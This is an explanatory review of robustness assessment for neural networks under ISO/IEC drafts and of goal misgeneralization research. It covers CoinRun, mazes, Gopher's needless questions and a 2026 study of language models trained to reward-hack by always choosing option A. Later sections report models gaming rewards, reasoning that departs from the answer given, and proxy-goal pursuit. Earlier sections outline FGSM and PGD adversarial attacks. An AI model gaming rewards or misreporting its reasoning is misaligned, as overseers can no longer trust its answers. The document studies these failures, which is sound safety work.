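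The estimate also depends on how the team generates the noise. The symmetrical example network in the previous section, $g(x) = 1 - |x|$, changes its label when the brightness changes by more than 1. If every change between −1.2 and 1.2 is equally likely, the network fails about 17% of the time. If the changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, it fails 1.2% of the time, and with a standard deviation of 0.2, less than once in a million. A company with a critical probability of 0.1% could therefore make the same network pass or fail by choosing the noise. The noise should be based on measurements from the place where the network will be used.

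ISO/IEC acknowledges that these methods are not sound, but claims that they "can explore the entire input space and provide counter-examples" (December 2025 draft of Part 3). They do provide counterexamples when they find a failure, but they can explore the entire input space only in the weak sense that random sampling might select any input. As the example of small colour pictures showed, a sample can cover only a tiny fraction of even a modest input space.

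### Entropy and dropout

The same draft clause includes two measures of a network's uncertainty. Shannon entropy describes how widely the network spreads its probability over the possible labels:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A network that gives "car" and "aeroplane" 50% each has an entropy of 1 bit. If it gives "car" 99%, its entropy is about 0.08 bits. ISO/IEC treats lower entropy across all predictions as a sign of greater robustness.

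The entropy formula does not include the correct label, so a network that is 99% sure an aeroplane is a car has the same low entropy as one that is 99% sure about a real car. Jacobsen and colleagues' composite pictures produced the same probabilities as certain photographs, so no entropy test could have told them apart.

A developer can also lower the entropy without changing any of the network's answers. Suppose a network gives one label a score of 2 and the other a score of 0. The standard formula converts these scores to probabilities of about 88% and 12%, with an entropy of 0.53 bits. Multiplying all the scores by three keeps the same label ranked first but cuts the entropy to about 0.02 bits.

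Monte Carlo dropout measures how much the output depends on particular parts of the network. The program runs the same input many times, switching off a different random selection of the network's elements each time. If the outputs vary little for most inputs, the network counts as robust under the draft. ISO/IEC notes that the repeated runs take a lot of computation and suggests doing fewer of them or applying dropout only to some layers.

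Dropout can expose an answer that depends on a few fragile elements. However, it disturbs the network rather than the input, so it does not directly measure the effect of noise or fog. A network that has firmly learned the wrong answer will also give it consistently. Both measures are probably more useful for deciding which inputs a person should check than for deciding whether a system is robust.

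An entropy of 0.3 bits or a low variance cannot be compared directly with the pass mark in this clause, which is a critical probability of violating a stated property. The team would first have to use labelled test data to show how often networks with those values give wrong answers.

### Curvature of the output

The remaining approach relies on the manifold assumption, which holds that real data occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. For example, photographs of a car turning on a platform may each contain thousands of pixel values, but only the car's angle changes. The photographs therefore lie along a single loop in a space with thousands of dimensions. The network maps this loop to a loop of outputs.

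In the draft clause "Robustness assessment through curvature analysis", ISO/IEC reports an argument that a robust network produces a simple output surface with little curvature. It cites a 2024 method by Sekmen and Bilgin that uses the surfaces of both the training data and the outputs.

Low curvature alone is weak evidence of robustness. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by 100 makes a loop traced by those outputs 100 times larger, so it curves less sharply. Unless the method corrects for scale, the network looks more robust even though every small change in the input now has 100 times the effect on the output. Comparing curvature makes most sense for networks that do the same task about equally well and produce outputs on the same scale.

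### Adversarial testing

Random tests can easily miss worst-case failures. In a simple classifier for grey pictures of 40 by 40 pixels, the largest permitted change to any one pixel might move the margin by one unit, and the margin might start at 400 units. An attacker who changes all 1,600 pixels in the harmful direction moves the margin by 1,600 units, four times the amount needed to change the classification. If each pixel instead moves up or down at random by the same amount, most of the changes cancel, and the margin typically moves by about $\sqrt{1600} = 40$ units. The chance of reaching 400 is less than one in $10^{21}$, so this network would pass any random noise test that a company could afford to run.

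Real networks are more complicated but have the same weakness, as Rauter and colleagues showed with adversarial noise. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish robustness to deliberate attacks from robustness to random corruption. The bound that Levene and Harris propose concerns random noise, so it would not protect a system against deliberate attacks.

In the draft's very short clause on adversarial robustness, ISO/IEC suggests measuring the share of inputs that a network misclassifies under a fixed maximum perturbation. One method it names, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then changes all the pixels at once by the maximum amount. Another, Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps, recalculating the direction each time and bringing the image back within the limit whenever a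 step exceeds it.

The misclassification rate under attack includes inputs that the network already got wrong without the attack. Suppose a network classifies 940 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 300 of those. Its misclassification rate under attack is 36%, including six percentage points from the 60 pictures it already got wrong. The attack success rate counts only pictures that the network had classified correctly, so it is about 32%. A report should state which rate it gives.

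The measured performance drop and failure rate depend on the strength of the attack as well as on the network. One example is the network $g(x) = 1 - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, with input changes of up to 0.8 allowed. At $x = 0$ the slope is zero, so FGSM and PGD cannot find a direction to move in from there, and the network passes both tests. But at $x = 0.8$ the margin is −0.2, so the label has changed. PGD with a random start finds this failure whenever it starts above 0.5, which happens 19% of the time. Ten random starts raise the chance to 87%.

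Tamponi and colleagues cite research showing that training on adversarial examples made from poor data can make a network look more robust than it is against weaker attacks such as PGD, one of the methods the draft names. The kidney cancer study they describe used FGSM, PGD and four other attacks, including one that searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, one that makes random changes, and one that combines several attacks.

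The assessor should report the attack method, the maximum change to the input, the number of steps and the number of starting points. ISO/IEC requires documentation of any algorithm that transforms test data, which should cover most of these details. But the draft sets no minimum strength for the attack, so a company can document a weak attack and report a result that overstates robustness.

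## Field trials, testing after the fact, benchmarks and monitoring in use

A statistical test covers only the conditions in its dataset, which someone has to think of beforehand. Empirical methods have users try the system or a judge assess its output, so they can reveal conditions that nobody listed. ISO/IEC uses them to complement an assessment when statistical and formal approaches "are not sufficient or viable" (published Part 1, clause 4.2, public preview). The same clause gives "is the observed behaviour satisfactory?" as a typical question for these methods. To assess robustness, the evaluator then asks whether the answer stays the same in other scenarios.

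Clause 7 of Part 1 covers field trials, a posteriori testing and benchmarking in about three pages. Only the clause's headings are public, in tables of contents such as DIN's. Part 1's bibliography is also free to read in the Russian edition, ГОСТ Р's *Информационные технологии (ИТ). Интеллект искусственный. Оценка робастности нейронных сетей* (2022). Items 33 to 53 probably belong to clause 7, because they come between works on formal methods and works on data perturbation, the subject of Annex A. They range from a trial of automated border control at Stansted Airport to a field test of programs that advise Irish wheat farmers on when to spray fungicide.

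### Field trials

ISO/IEC defines a field trial as a "trial of a new system in actual situations for which it is intended", possibly with a restricted group of users (published Part 1, clause 3.2, public preview). According to a note, a situation includes how the system is used as well as its environment. For the German speech recogniser, the situation would include how far people sit from the microphone and whether they read the transcript before sending it.

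A trial in one office measures performance only there, so to learn about robustness the company has to compare several offices, or the same office on quiet and busy days. Because the definition covers only situations for which the system is intended, such a trial mostly tests in-domain robustness. Another team may be unable to reproduce the result, since users' opinions are subjective and the conditions of a particular busy day will not recur.

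Google developed a neural network that examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In tests on stored photographs, it did about as well as specialists. Beede, Baylor and colleagues later studied its use in eleven clinics in Thailand by watching nurses at work and interviewing them (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede, the lead researcher, explains that studying how care is delivered can show where an algorithm might help or hinder it.

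In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too low in quality to grade. Many clinics had no room that nurses could darken properly, and bright light shrinks the pupils, which makes the retina harder to photograph. Slow internet connections also delayed the uploads. Patients whose photographs were rejected could have to see a specialist elsewhere, and for some the hospital was far away.

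A laboratory test can miss all of this, especially if its accuracy figure counts only the photographs that the system grades. If the system rejects 21% of all photographs and grades 95% of the rest correctly, only about 75% of all photographs receive a correct grade.

The designers intended the refusals, because they preferred no answer to a doubtful one. Under ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3, an assessor could count it in the system's favour that it hands such cases to a person. But this helps the patient only if a specialist is within reach, and the assessor can't learn that from the photographs.

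*From Proof of Concept to Production*, a letter in a deeplearning.ai newsletter, concludes from the study that the technology "isn't working well in production yet". That conclusion seems fair for these clinics. However, Beede and colleagues mainly observed and interviewed people, so their study is weak evidence about how accurately the network graded the photographs it accepted.

### Testing after the fact

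*A posteriori* is Latin for "from what comes after". Several references that seem to belong under this heading concern machine translation, which suggests that people judge the system's output after it is produced, instead of comparing it with an answer prepared beforehand.

Translation shows why this can be necessary. If the prepared answer is "Der Arzt kommt später" ("The doctor is coming later"), a program might produce "Der Doktor trifft später ein", which means nearly the same thing. Only two of its five words match, so a score based on matching words would be poor, even though a German speaker would accept the sentence.

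The drawback is that judges disagree. A team can measure how much with Cohen's kappa, which ISO/IEC includes in clause 5.2.4.2 of the published Part 1, mainly as a check on the quality of human annotations:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two listeners each call 80 of 100 transcripts usable, and they give the same verdict on 84. By chance they would agree on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$, so kappa is $(0.84 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.5$. They have covered only half the distance between chance and perfect agreement, which is less impressive than 84% sounds. If the share of usable transcripts then fell by three points in noise, the company could not easily tell whether the noise or the choice of listeners was responsible.

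### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with fixed scoring rules, which lets teams compare their systems. Classing benchmarking as an empirical method is odd, because a fixed dataset gives the reproducible measures that clause 4.2 of Part 1 associates with statistical methods. It may be classed this way because people use judgement to choose the tasks and, often, to decide on the correct answers.

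These choices can determine which system wins. Suppose recogniser A gets 95% of words right in quiet, 85% in mild noise and 60% in heavy noise, while B gets 86%, 82% and 78%. If each condition supplies a third of the words, B wins by 82% to 80%. If half the words come from quiet recordings and a quarter from each kind of noise, A wins by about 84% to 83%. The bibliography of Part 1 includes a 2018 paper on this problem by Maier-Hein and colleagues, "Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care".

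A company choosing a recogniser for a noisy workshop should therefore look at the separate results instead of the ranking. It should also ask whether the developers had the test data while building the system, because if they did, the score is probably too high.

### Assessment over a system's life

Even a good trial shows only how a system behaved during the trial. The December 2025 draft of Part 3 spreads robustness assessment over seven stages, from the first plans for a system to its retirement.

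| Stage | Main task in the draft | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Document robustness objectives and metrics, and set thresholds with reasons | Required, though thresholds may wait until development |
| Design and development | Describe the data and set thresholds for any newly identified risks | Required |
| Verification and validation | Test each part of the domain against its threshold | Required |
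| Deployment | Check the thresholds again after a change of arithmetic or technology | Recommended |
| Operation and monitoring | Regularly collect data from use and test against the same thresholds | Required |
| Re-evaluation | Repeat the earlier assessments and document how the network and domain have changed | Required if the life cycle includes this stage |
| Retirement | Carry out a final assessment, partly to help the designers of a replacement | Recommended |

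The word "should" is too weak for the check at deployment. As the draft stands, a team could validate a network on a server, convert it for a phone and sell it without testing the converted version for robustness. Rounding the weights can change the network's results, and so can doing the calculations in a different order. For example, if a computer that keeps seven digits adds 1 to 100,000,000, it gets 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If it subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. ISO/IEC requires any assessment of a change in arithmetic to account for such reordering where applicable.

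A company that keeps its old thresholds still has to choose a baseline. Suppose the speech company's server version gets 8% of words wrong in quiet and 12% in noise, its phone version gets 11% and 15.5% wrong, and the company allows a rise of up to five percentage points. The phone version passes if its error rate in noise is compared with its own 11% in quiet, a rise of 4.5 points, but fails if it is compared with the server version's 8%, a rise of 7.5 points. The company faces the same choice when it monitors a system that has slowly become worse in all conditions.

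### Monitoring in use

For ISO/IEC, the goal of monitoring is to verify that the domain of use is "still compatible with the one upon which it has been validated" (December 2025 draft of Part 3, "Operation and monitoring"). The organisation must regularly collect a dataset that represents the system's use and test the system on it against the thresholds from validation. It chooses how often to do this according to the risk, with more frequent checks for high-risk systems.

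The stated goal concerns the inputs, whereas the test against thresholds usually concerns performance, and either can change without the other. If the company's customers buy new microphones, the recordings change but the transcripts may be as good as before. In a factory that sorts parts, if the customer tightened the definition of a defect, the pictures of the parts would look the same but some of the network's answers would now be wrong. A team that compares only the inputs would miss these errors.

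Checking performance is also more expensive, because customers' dictation comes without correct transcripts. The company can compare noise levels automatically every day, but it may be able to pay for reference transcripts for only a few hundred recordings a month. Metamorphic tests are a cheap addition because they need no transcripts.

Comparing domains also depends on which attributes the team recorded. If the description of the CoinRun agent's domain leaves out the coin's position, levels with a moved coin can match the validated domain on every recorded attribute.

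Monitoring can help a team discover a missing attribute. The draft describes a bottom-up process that starts from observed disturbances, for example by collecting data on field failures to identify kinds of perturbation the team didn't know about. But somebody first has to recognise an event as a failure, and a user who is satisfied with a wrong result will not report it.

Some networks continue learning after deployment. The draft requires the organisation to assess each updated network on both the new data and the old. For instance, a speech recogniser that adapts to a growing number of Austrian customers could become less accurate for people from Hamburg, and a test on recent recordings alone might barely show the decline.

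### The Industrial AI Robustness Card

In *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025) turn this kind of assessment into a short document that a factory can fill in. They consider Part 1 too general for this purpose and think the formal methods in Part 2 are not broadly applicable to typical industrial systems. The card is for networks that process time series, such as a tank's temperature measured every minute. The example card is dated four days before the draft of Part 3, so it addresses similar problems independently and does not test that draft.

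The card has five sections: general information, intended use, data, evaluation and limitations. The data section describes the operational design domain, the conditions in which the developer expects the network to work well. A team can define it by setting an acceptable range for each sensor. The evaluation section reports several performance measures, the network's uncertainty, and its results in realistic stress tests, such as those with a noisy or missing sensor. Windmann and colleagues also match the sections to duties in the EU's AI Act, including those in Article 15.

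Unlike many earlier documentation templates, they include instructions for producing the evidence. For example, a team should train on earlier measurements and test on later ones, leaving a gap between the two periods. Two readings a minute apart are often almost identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training data in the test set and make the network look better than it is.

To measure how far a stress test departs from the training data, the team can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance,

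$$D = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|,$$

where $F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$ are the shares of readings at or below $x$ in the two datasets. If 20% of training temperatures are at or below 24 °C but 55% of those in the stress test are, $D$ is at least 0.35. The same calculation would work for monitoring. It treats one sensor at a time, though, so it can miss an unusual combination of readings that are each normal.

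The card also records whether the network's stated uncertainty is realistic. If a network gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, the team counts how often the range does, both in normal conditions and in each stress test. A fall to 70% would mean the network has become overconfident. The team must also report the width of the ranges, since a network could always include the true value by giving uselessly wide ones.

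Windmann and colleagues tried the card on a soft sensor, a program that estimates something difficult to measure directly from other measurements. Theirs forecasts the concentration of penicillin in an industrial fermentation tank, which would reduce the need for slow laboratory tests. The model is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of recurrent neural network, and all its data come from a simulator.

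They found that most of the work was organising the data and choosing the stress tests. Software could then produce the card fairly easily, including its measures and plots, and export it in a machine-readable format. The text of the paper gives no robustness scores for the sensor, so the case is evidence that a team can fill in the card, but it provides little evidence of how robust the sensor is.

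The evidence on monitoring is weaker still, because the sensor has never controlled a real tank. The card lists conditions that the stress tests omit, including rare mechanical faults and deposits building up on equipment over long periods. A field trial would be the natural way to find out how much these matter.

The card would need additions to meet the draft of Part 3. Windmann and colleagues recommend setting acceptance thresholds beforehand but don't require it, and they cover realistic disturbances rather than adversarial attacks. The card also covers only the model, not the complete system, so a factory would have to document separately what its operators do when the sensor's output is uncertain.

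## Goal misgeneralization: definition and experiments

After a distribution shift, a system can stay competent but pursue an unintended goal (goal misgeneralization), or it can act incompetently (capability misgeneralization). *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows both failures in the same agent. The agent moves around a simulated 3D world and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changes between episodes. During training, a partner controlled by another program often visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it.

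When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map. When they left its view unchanged but gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed the partner around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It scored far worse than an agent making random moves, even though its input included the rewards it had just received.

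### Two definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) defines goal misgeneralization in agents that learn from reward as earning low reward in the test environment while still acting in a goal-directed way. The researchers judge whether behavior is goal-directed by comparing two probabilities, and they call the learned goal the agent's "behavioral objective".

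Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization covers any system that learns. It applies when, in the test setting, the system is capable of achieving the intended goal but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. A system counts as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well, perhaps with a better prompt or a little extra training, is quick compared with training it from scratch. Shah and colleagues call this account of capability provisional.

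The definitions differ on systems that could not have achieved the intended goal anyway. Suppose a CoinRun test puts the coin on a high ledge, and the agent has never learned the jump it needs and could not learn it quickly. The agent runs past the ledge to the right-hand end of the level, dodging every enemy. Langosco and colleagues would class this as goal misgeneralization, because the agent earns no reward but still acts in a goal-directed way, while Shah and colleagues would class it as capability misgeneralization.

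Shah and colleagues think their definition identifies the worrying cases more precisely, and it does exclude systems that would have failed even with the right goal. But it requires an assessor to find out what the system could have done, which is harder than recording what it did.

A more recent formal definition, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), requires the agent to be robustly capable of pursuing some other goal on the shifted inputs while doing very badly at the correct one. All three definitions are meant to exclude systems that have merely broken down.

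### The CoinRun agent

Langosco and colleagues published the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, and the best known uses CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which also ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

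The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The CoinRun reward was correct throughout, but the agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization. It distinguishes this failure from goal misspecification, in which the goal people give the system poorly represents what they want.

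To see how consistent the failure was, Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, made the agent go for the coin much more often, and larger shares helped more. The researchers recorded a capability failure if an agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralization if it missed a moved coin and reached the end of the level.

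An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. The researchers therefore estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it could not see it. Their agent missed the coin less often than this estimate, even when it had trained only with the coin at the end, so the coin may have had some influence on it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different network and training method, and their agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not. They also found that agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

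Moving the coin showed that the agent's goal was not to collect coins, but its behaviour could also fit several other goals, such as moving right or reaching the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these two by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

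In the same experiment, the trained network's two outputs were inconsistent with each other. These outputs are an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had always been, and then fell as the actor kept going right. In 950 test images, showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate. Anyone inferring the agent's goal from the critic alone would have concluded that the goal was to reach the wall, and would have been wrong about what the agent does next.

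### Mazes, keys and chests

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. Larger regions gave better results, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

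That result is less encouraging than the 2% in CoinRun. Part of the reason may be that a coin in the middle of a level is strong evidence against "move right", while cheese two squares from the corner is only weak evidence against "go to the corner". But Shah and colleagues needed to spread the coin over only a fifth of the level. The experiments don't show how much variety a training set needs in general.

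In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line was in the way). This is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, since an agent meant to seek yellow things would have generalised correctly. The training reward was the same for both goals, so the intended goal is defined here only by what the designers would say if asked.

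It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes, and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. The two studies used different objects, mazes and training, any of which could explain their opposite results.

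In the last of these environments, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

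The researchers describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". This is looser than "move right" and would fit a wide range of behaviour. The example is still useful because keys are a means to the intended goal, whereas in CoinRun the right-hand end was only where the coin happened to be.

### What has to be true for it to happen

Langosco and colleagues propose two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities. Otherwise the agent tends to memorise moves that stop working when anything changes, which is capability misgeneralization. Second, there must be a proxy, meaning another goal that is correlated with the intended one in training but diverges from it in the test. For the CoinRun agent, the proxy is reaching the right-hand end of the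 level.

The researchers consider both conditions weak, since most real problems require varied training and contain plenty of proxies. Even when both conditions hold, whether the agent learns the proxy depends on what the network and the training method favour. A proxy may be simpler than the intended goal, or it may give more frequent feedback, as keys do compared with chests. The researchers compare this with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but left them caring more about things like food and love.

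The first condition means that variety alone does not guarantee robustness. More variety in obstacles and enemies makes the CoinRun agent better at getting through levels, but if the coin never moves, it does nothing to separate the two goals. The agent failed even though Langosco and colleagues built their levels from a benchmark that its designers had made varied specifically to encourage generalisation.

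### Needless questions and other cases

Shah and colleagues looked for the failure beyond agents trained with reward. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten worked arithmetic examples. In each, the computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then gave the answer. Gopher adapted correctly to problems with one or three unknowns, but it still asked a question when there were none. Given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6", it correctly answered 8.

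Gopher could clearly do the sum, so this is not a failure of arithmetic. Its behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering, which was consistent with the intended goal in all ten examples. Gopher followed this pattern even though the prompt told it to give the value once it knew all the variables.

In another case, Shah and colleagues changed only the length of the episodes. The agent had to collect apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. They trained it on 25-step episodes, when monsters are almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Later in these longer episodes, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters during training and did not have this problem. The agent caused the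 shift itself by destroying the monsters, so a tester who looked only for external changes would have missed it.

Most of these examples come from environments that researchers designed to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such examples give little evidence of how common the failure is in practice. The agent that follows its partner is better evidence, because researchers came across its behaviour in a system they had not built to produce it.

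### Training language models on answers in one position

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a close equivalent of the coin experiment for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and made two versions of the 1,266 training questions. The right answer was always option A in one version and was in a random position in the other. The two versions were otherwise the same, and every question was labelled correctly.

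The researchers used reinforcement learning to train ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A model earned reward for using the right format and choosing the right option, but not for good reasoning. In the A-only version, the right answer was always A, so a model could earn the same reward by always choosing A as by solving the problem. They then tested each model on 135 new questions in which the right answer's position was random.

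Many of the smaller models chose A almost every time after A-only training. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters got about 67% of answers right after ordinary training. After A-only training, it chose A on 99% of questions and got 26% right, about what guessing would achieve. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and the share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided the shortcut. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the Llama model is bigger than some of the models that avoided it.

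The results so far could reflect a loss of mathematical ability, so Mishra and colleagues checked whether the model's written reasoning reached the right answer even when it chose the wrong option. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that one juice box costs 2 dollars more than another. Option D was 2, but the model chose A, which was 3. The researchers call this reasoning-answer decoupling and measured it in two ways. A simple program compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, and another language model judged whether the reasoning supported that answer. The table shows the share of test questions affected, averaged over training runs.

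| Model | Program, random positions | Program, always A | Model as judge, random positions | Model as judge, always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.7% | 9.9% | 31.1% | 26.9% |

For three of these models, both measures rise sharply after A-only training, which is good evidence that the models could still do much of the mathematics. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the judge's figure for Qwen2.5-3B is more than three times the program's. The judge also detected decoupling in almost a third of Gemma 3 1B's answers after ordinary training, so at least for weak models it seems to detect something other than the effect of A-only training.

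The habit of answering A sometimes spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered A 77% of the time on average after A-only training and 27% after ordinary training. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when that was option A and never when it was option B, so it was evidently choosing by letter rather than by content. The researchers treat both results only as indications, because the question about killing was a single prompt and the general-knowledge test was small.

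Finally, they gave the affected models 200 more steps of training with the answers in random positions. Some returned to normal. Others improved on mathematics but kept choosing A elsewhere. In two of its training runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. A developer who retested only the mathematics could easily overestimate how much the retraining had fixed.

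### The same questions with different labels

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, designed their experiment to rule out lost ability as the cause of failure. They used two sets of the same science questions, which differed only in the label before each question, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". They first trained Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers the A questions correctly and refuses the B questions, and "Bob" does the reverse. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

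Next they used reinforcement learning on the A questions only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the B questions fell from 40% to zero. The model now answered as Alice almost every time, including on the B questions, where Alice refuses. Training on the B questions had the opposite effect. The questions were the same, so the model cannot have forgotten the science.

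The researchers explain this with a simple model in which the system is a mixture of policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing outputs:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x).$$

Here $w_i$ is the probability of using policy $i$. Let $r_i$ be its average reward on the training tasks and $\bar r$ the average for the whole mixture. If training changes only the weights, and each weight depends on an adjustable score $\eta_i$ (through the standard softmax formula), the score changes at the rate

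$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

A policy's score rises when it does better than average, and the weight of every policy below the best eventually shrinks to zero. The formula does not include how a policy would behave on other tasks. If two policies share the highest reward, the one with more weight at the start gains faster. In CoinRun, "collect the coin" and "move right" earn much the same reward in training, so under this model training would favour whichever the network was more inclined to do from the beginning. Real training also changes the policies themselves, so the model is only a rough guide.

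Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built the refusals into the model, and they do not claim that natural failures look much like this. The experiment shows that reward on one set of tasks can destroy performance on another even though the model can still do those tasks. It provides little evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralization with emergent misalignment as unintended generalization. In emergent misalignment, training a language model on a narrow task, such as giving harmful advice, makes it behave badly much more widely. However, harmful advice is bad training data, whereas every rewarded answer in the A-only experiment was correct.

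### A goal or only a shortcut

One could reasonably object that none of these systems has a goal. A model that always chooses A has learned a shortcut, as Mishra and colleagues themselves call it. Even the CoinRun agent may have no internal representation of the end of the level, and may just press "right" whenever nothing is in the way.

In both 2022 papers, a goal is a description of a system's behaviour. Shah and colleagues say that a system need not represent its goal internally or desire anything. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can usefully explain a system by treating it as if it had aims. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can occur in a system that does not search for ways to achieve an objective, and that their experiments do not show such a search.

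This reply makes the objection less serious but creates another problem. Shah and colleagues are willing to say that an image classifier has the goal of detecting snow if it calls every dog in the snow a wolf. If every consistent mistake counts as a goal, the word adds little to "shortcut". They partly avoid this by choosing examples in which the system does nearly as well as possible at some non-trivial task. Running through a level full of enemies meets that standard, but always choosing A hardly does. The experiment with A still gives better evidence than CoinRun that the system kept the ability it needed for the intended goal.

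Brown and Young offer some evidence that trained agents can have something more like preferences. They took 108 agents, each trained to reach one object or two objects in turn, and put them in mazes with pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that they had never seen. If an agent has consistent preferences, one score per object should predict its choices:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

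For example, if an agent chooses a cross over a ring 73% of the time, and a ring over a diamond 73% of the time, it should choose the cross over the diamond about 88% of the time. The researchers calculated the scores from some of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. About 90% of these predictions were correct. The training didn't require this consistency. However, an agent that simply heads for whatever looks most like its training object would also produce consistent scores. The result therefore supports describing these agents by their goals, but it doesn't show that they contain goals.

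The practical reason to distinguish the two failures is that their consequences differ. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but one that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to cause much worse outcomes. For example, the agent that followed its partner into repeated penalties would have done better if it had been stuck at the edge of the map.

Goal misgeneralization can be hard to tell apart from capability failure. In slides presenting their work, Langosco and colleagues give a clear case of capability failure, in which changing the contrast of the CoinRun picture corrupts what the agent sees. But they also suggest that an agent trained with a fixed coin "might not recognize the coin" in a new place. If that is why the agent runs past the coin, it arguably lacks an ability needed for the intended goal. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, whether this counts as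 a capability failure would depend on how quickly someone could tune the agent to collect moved coins. The 2% experiment doesn't settle this, because it used newly trained agents.

Langosco and colleagues concede that capabilities and goals are difficult to separate in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. They argue that the distinction is clearer in reinforcement learning, because an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how its environment works, and its goal to the reward. This distinction helps with games, but the language models people use today were trained with both methods.

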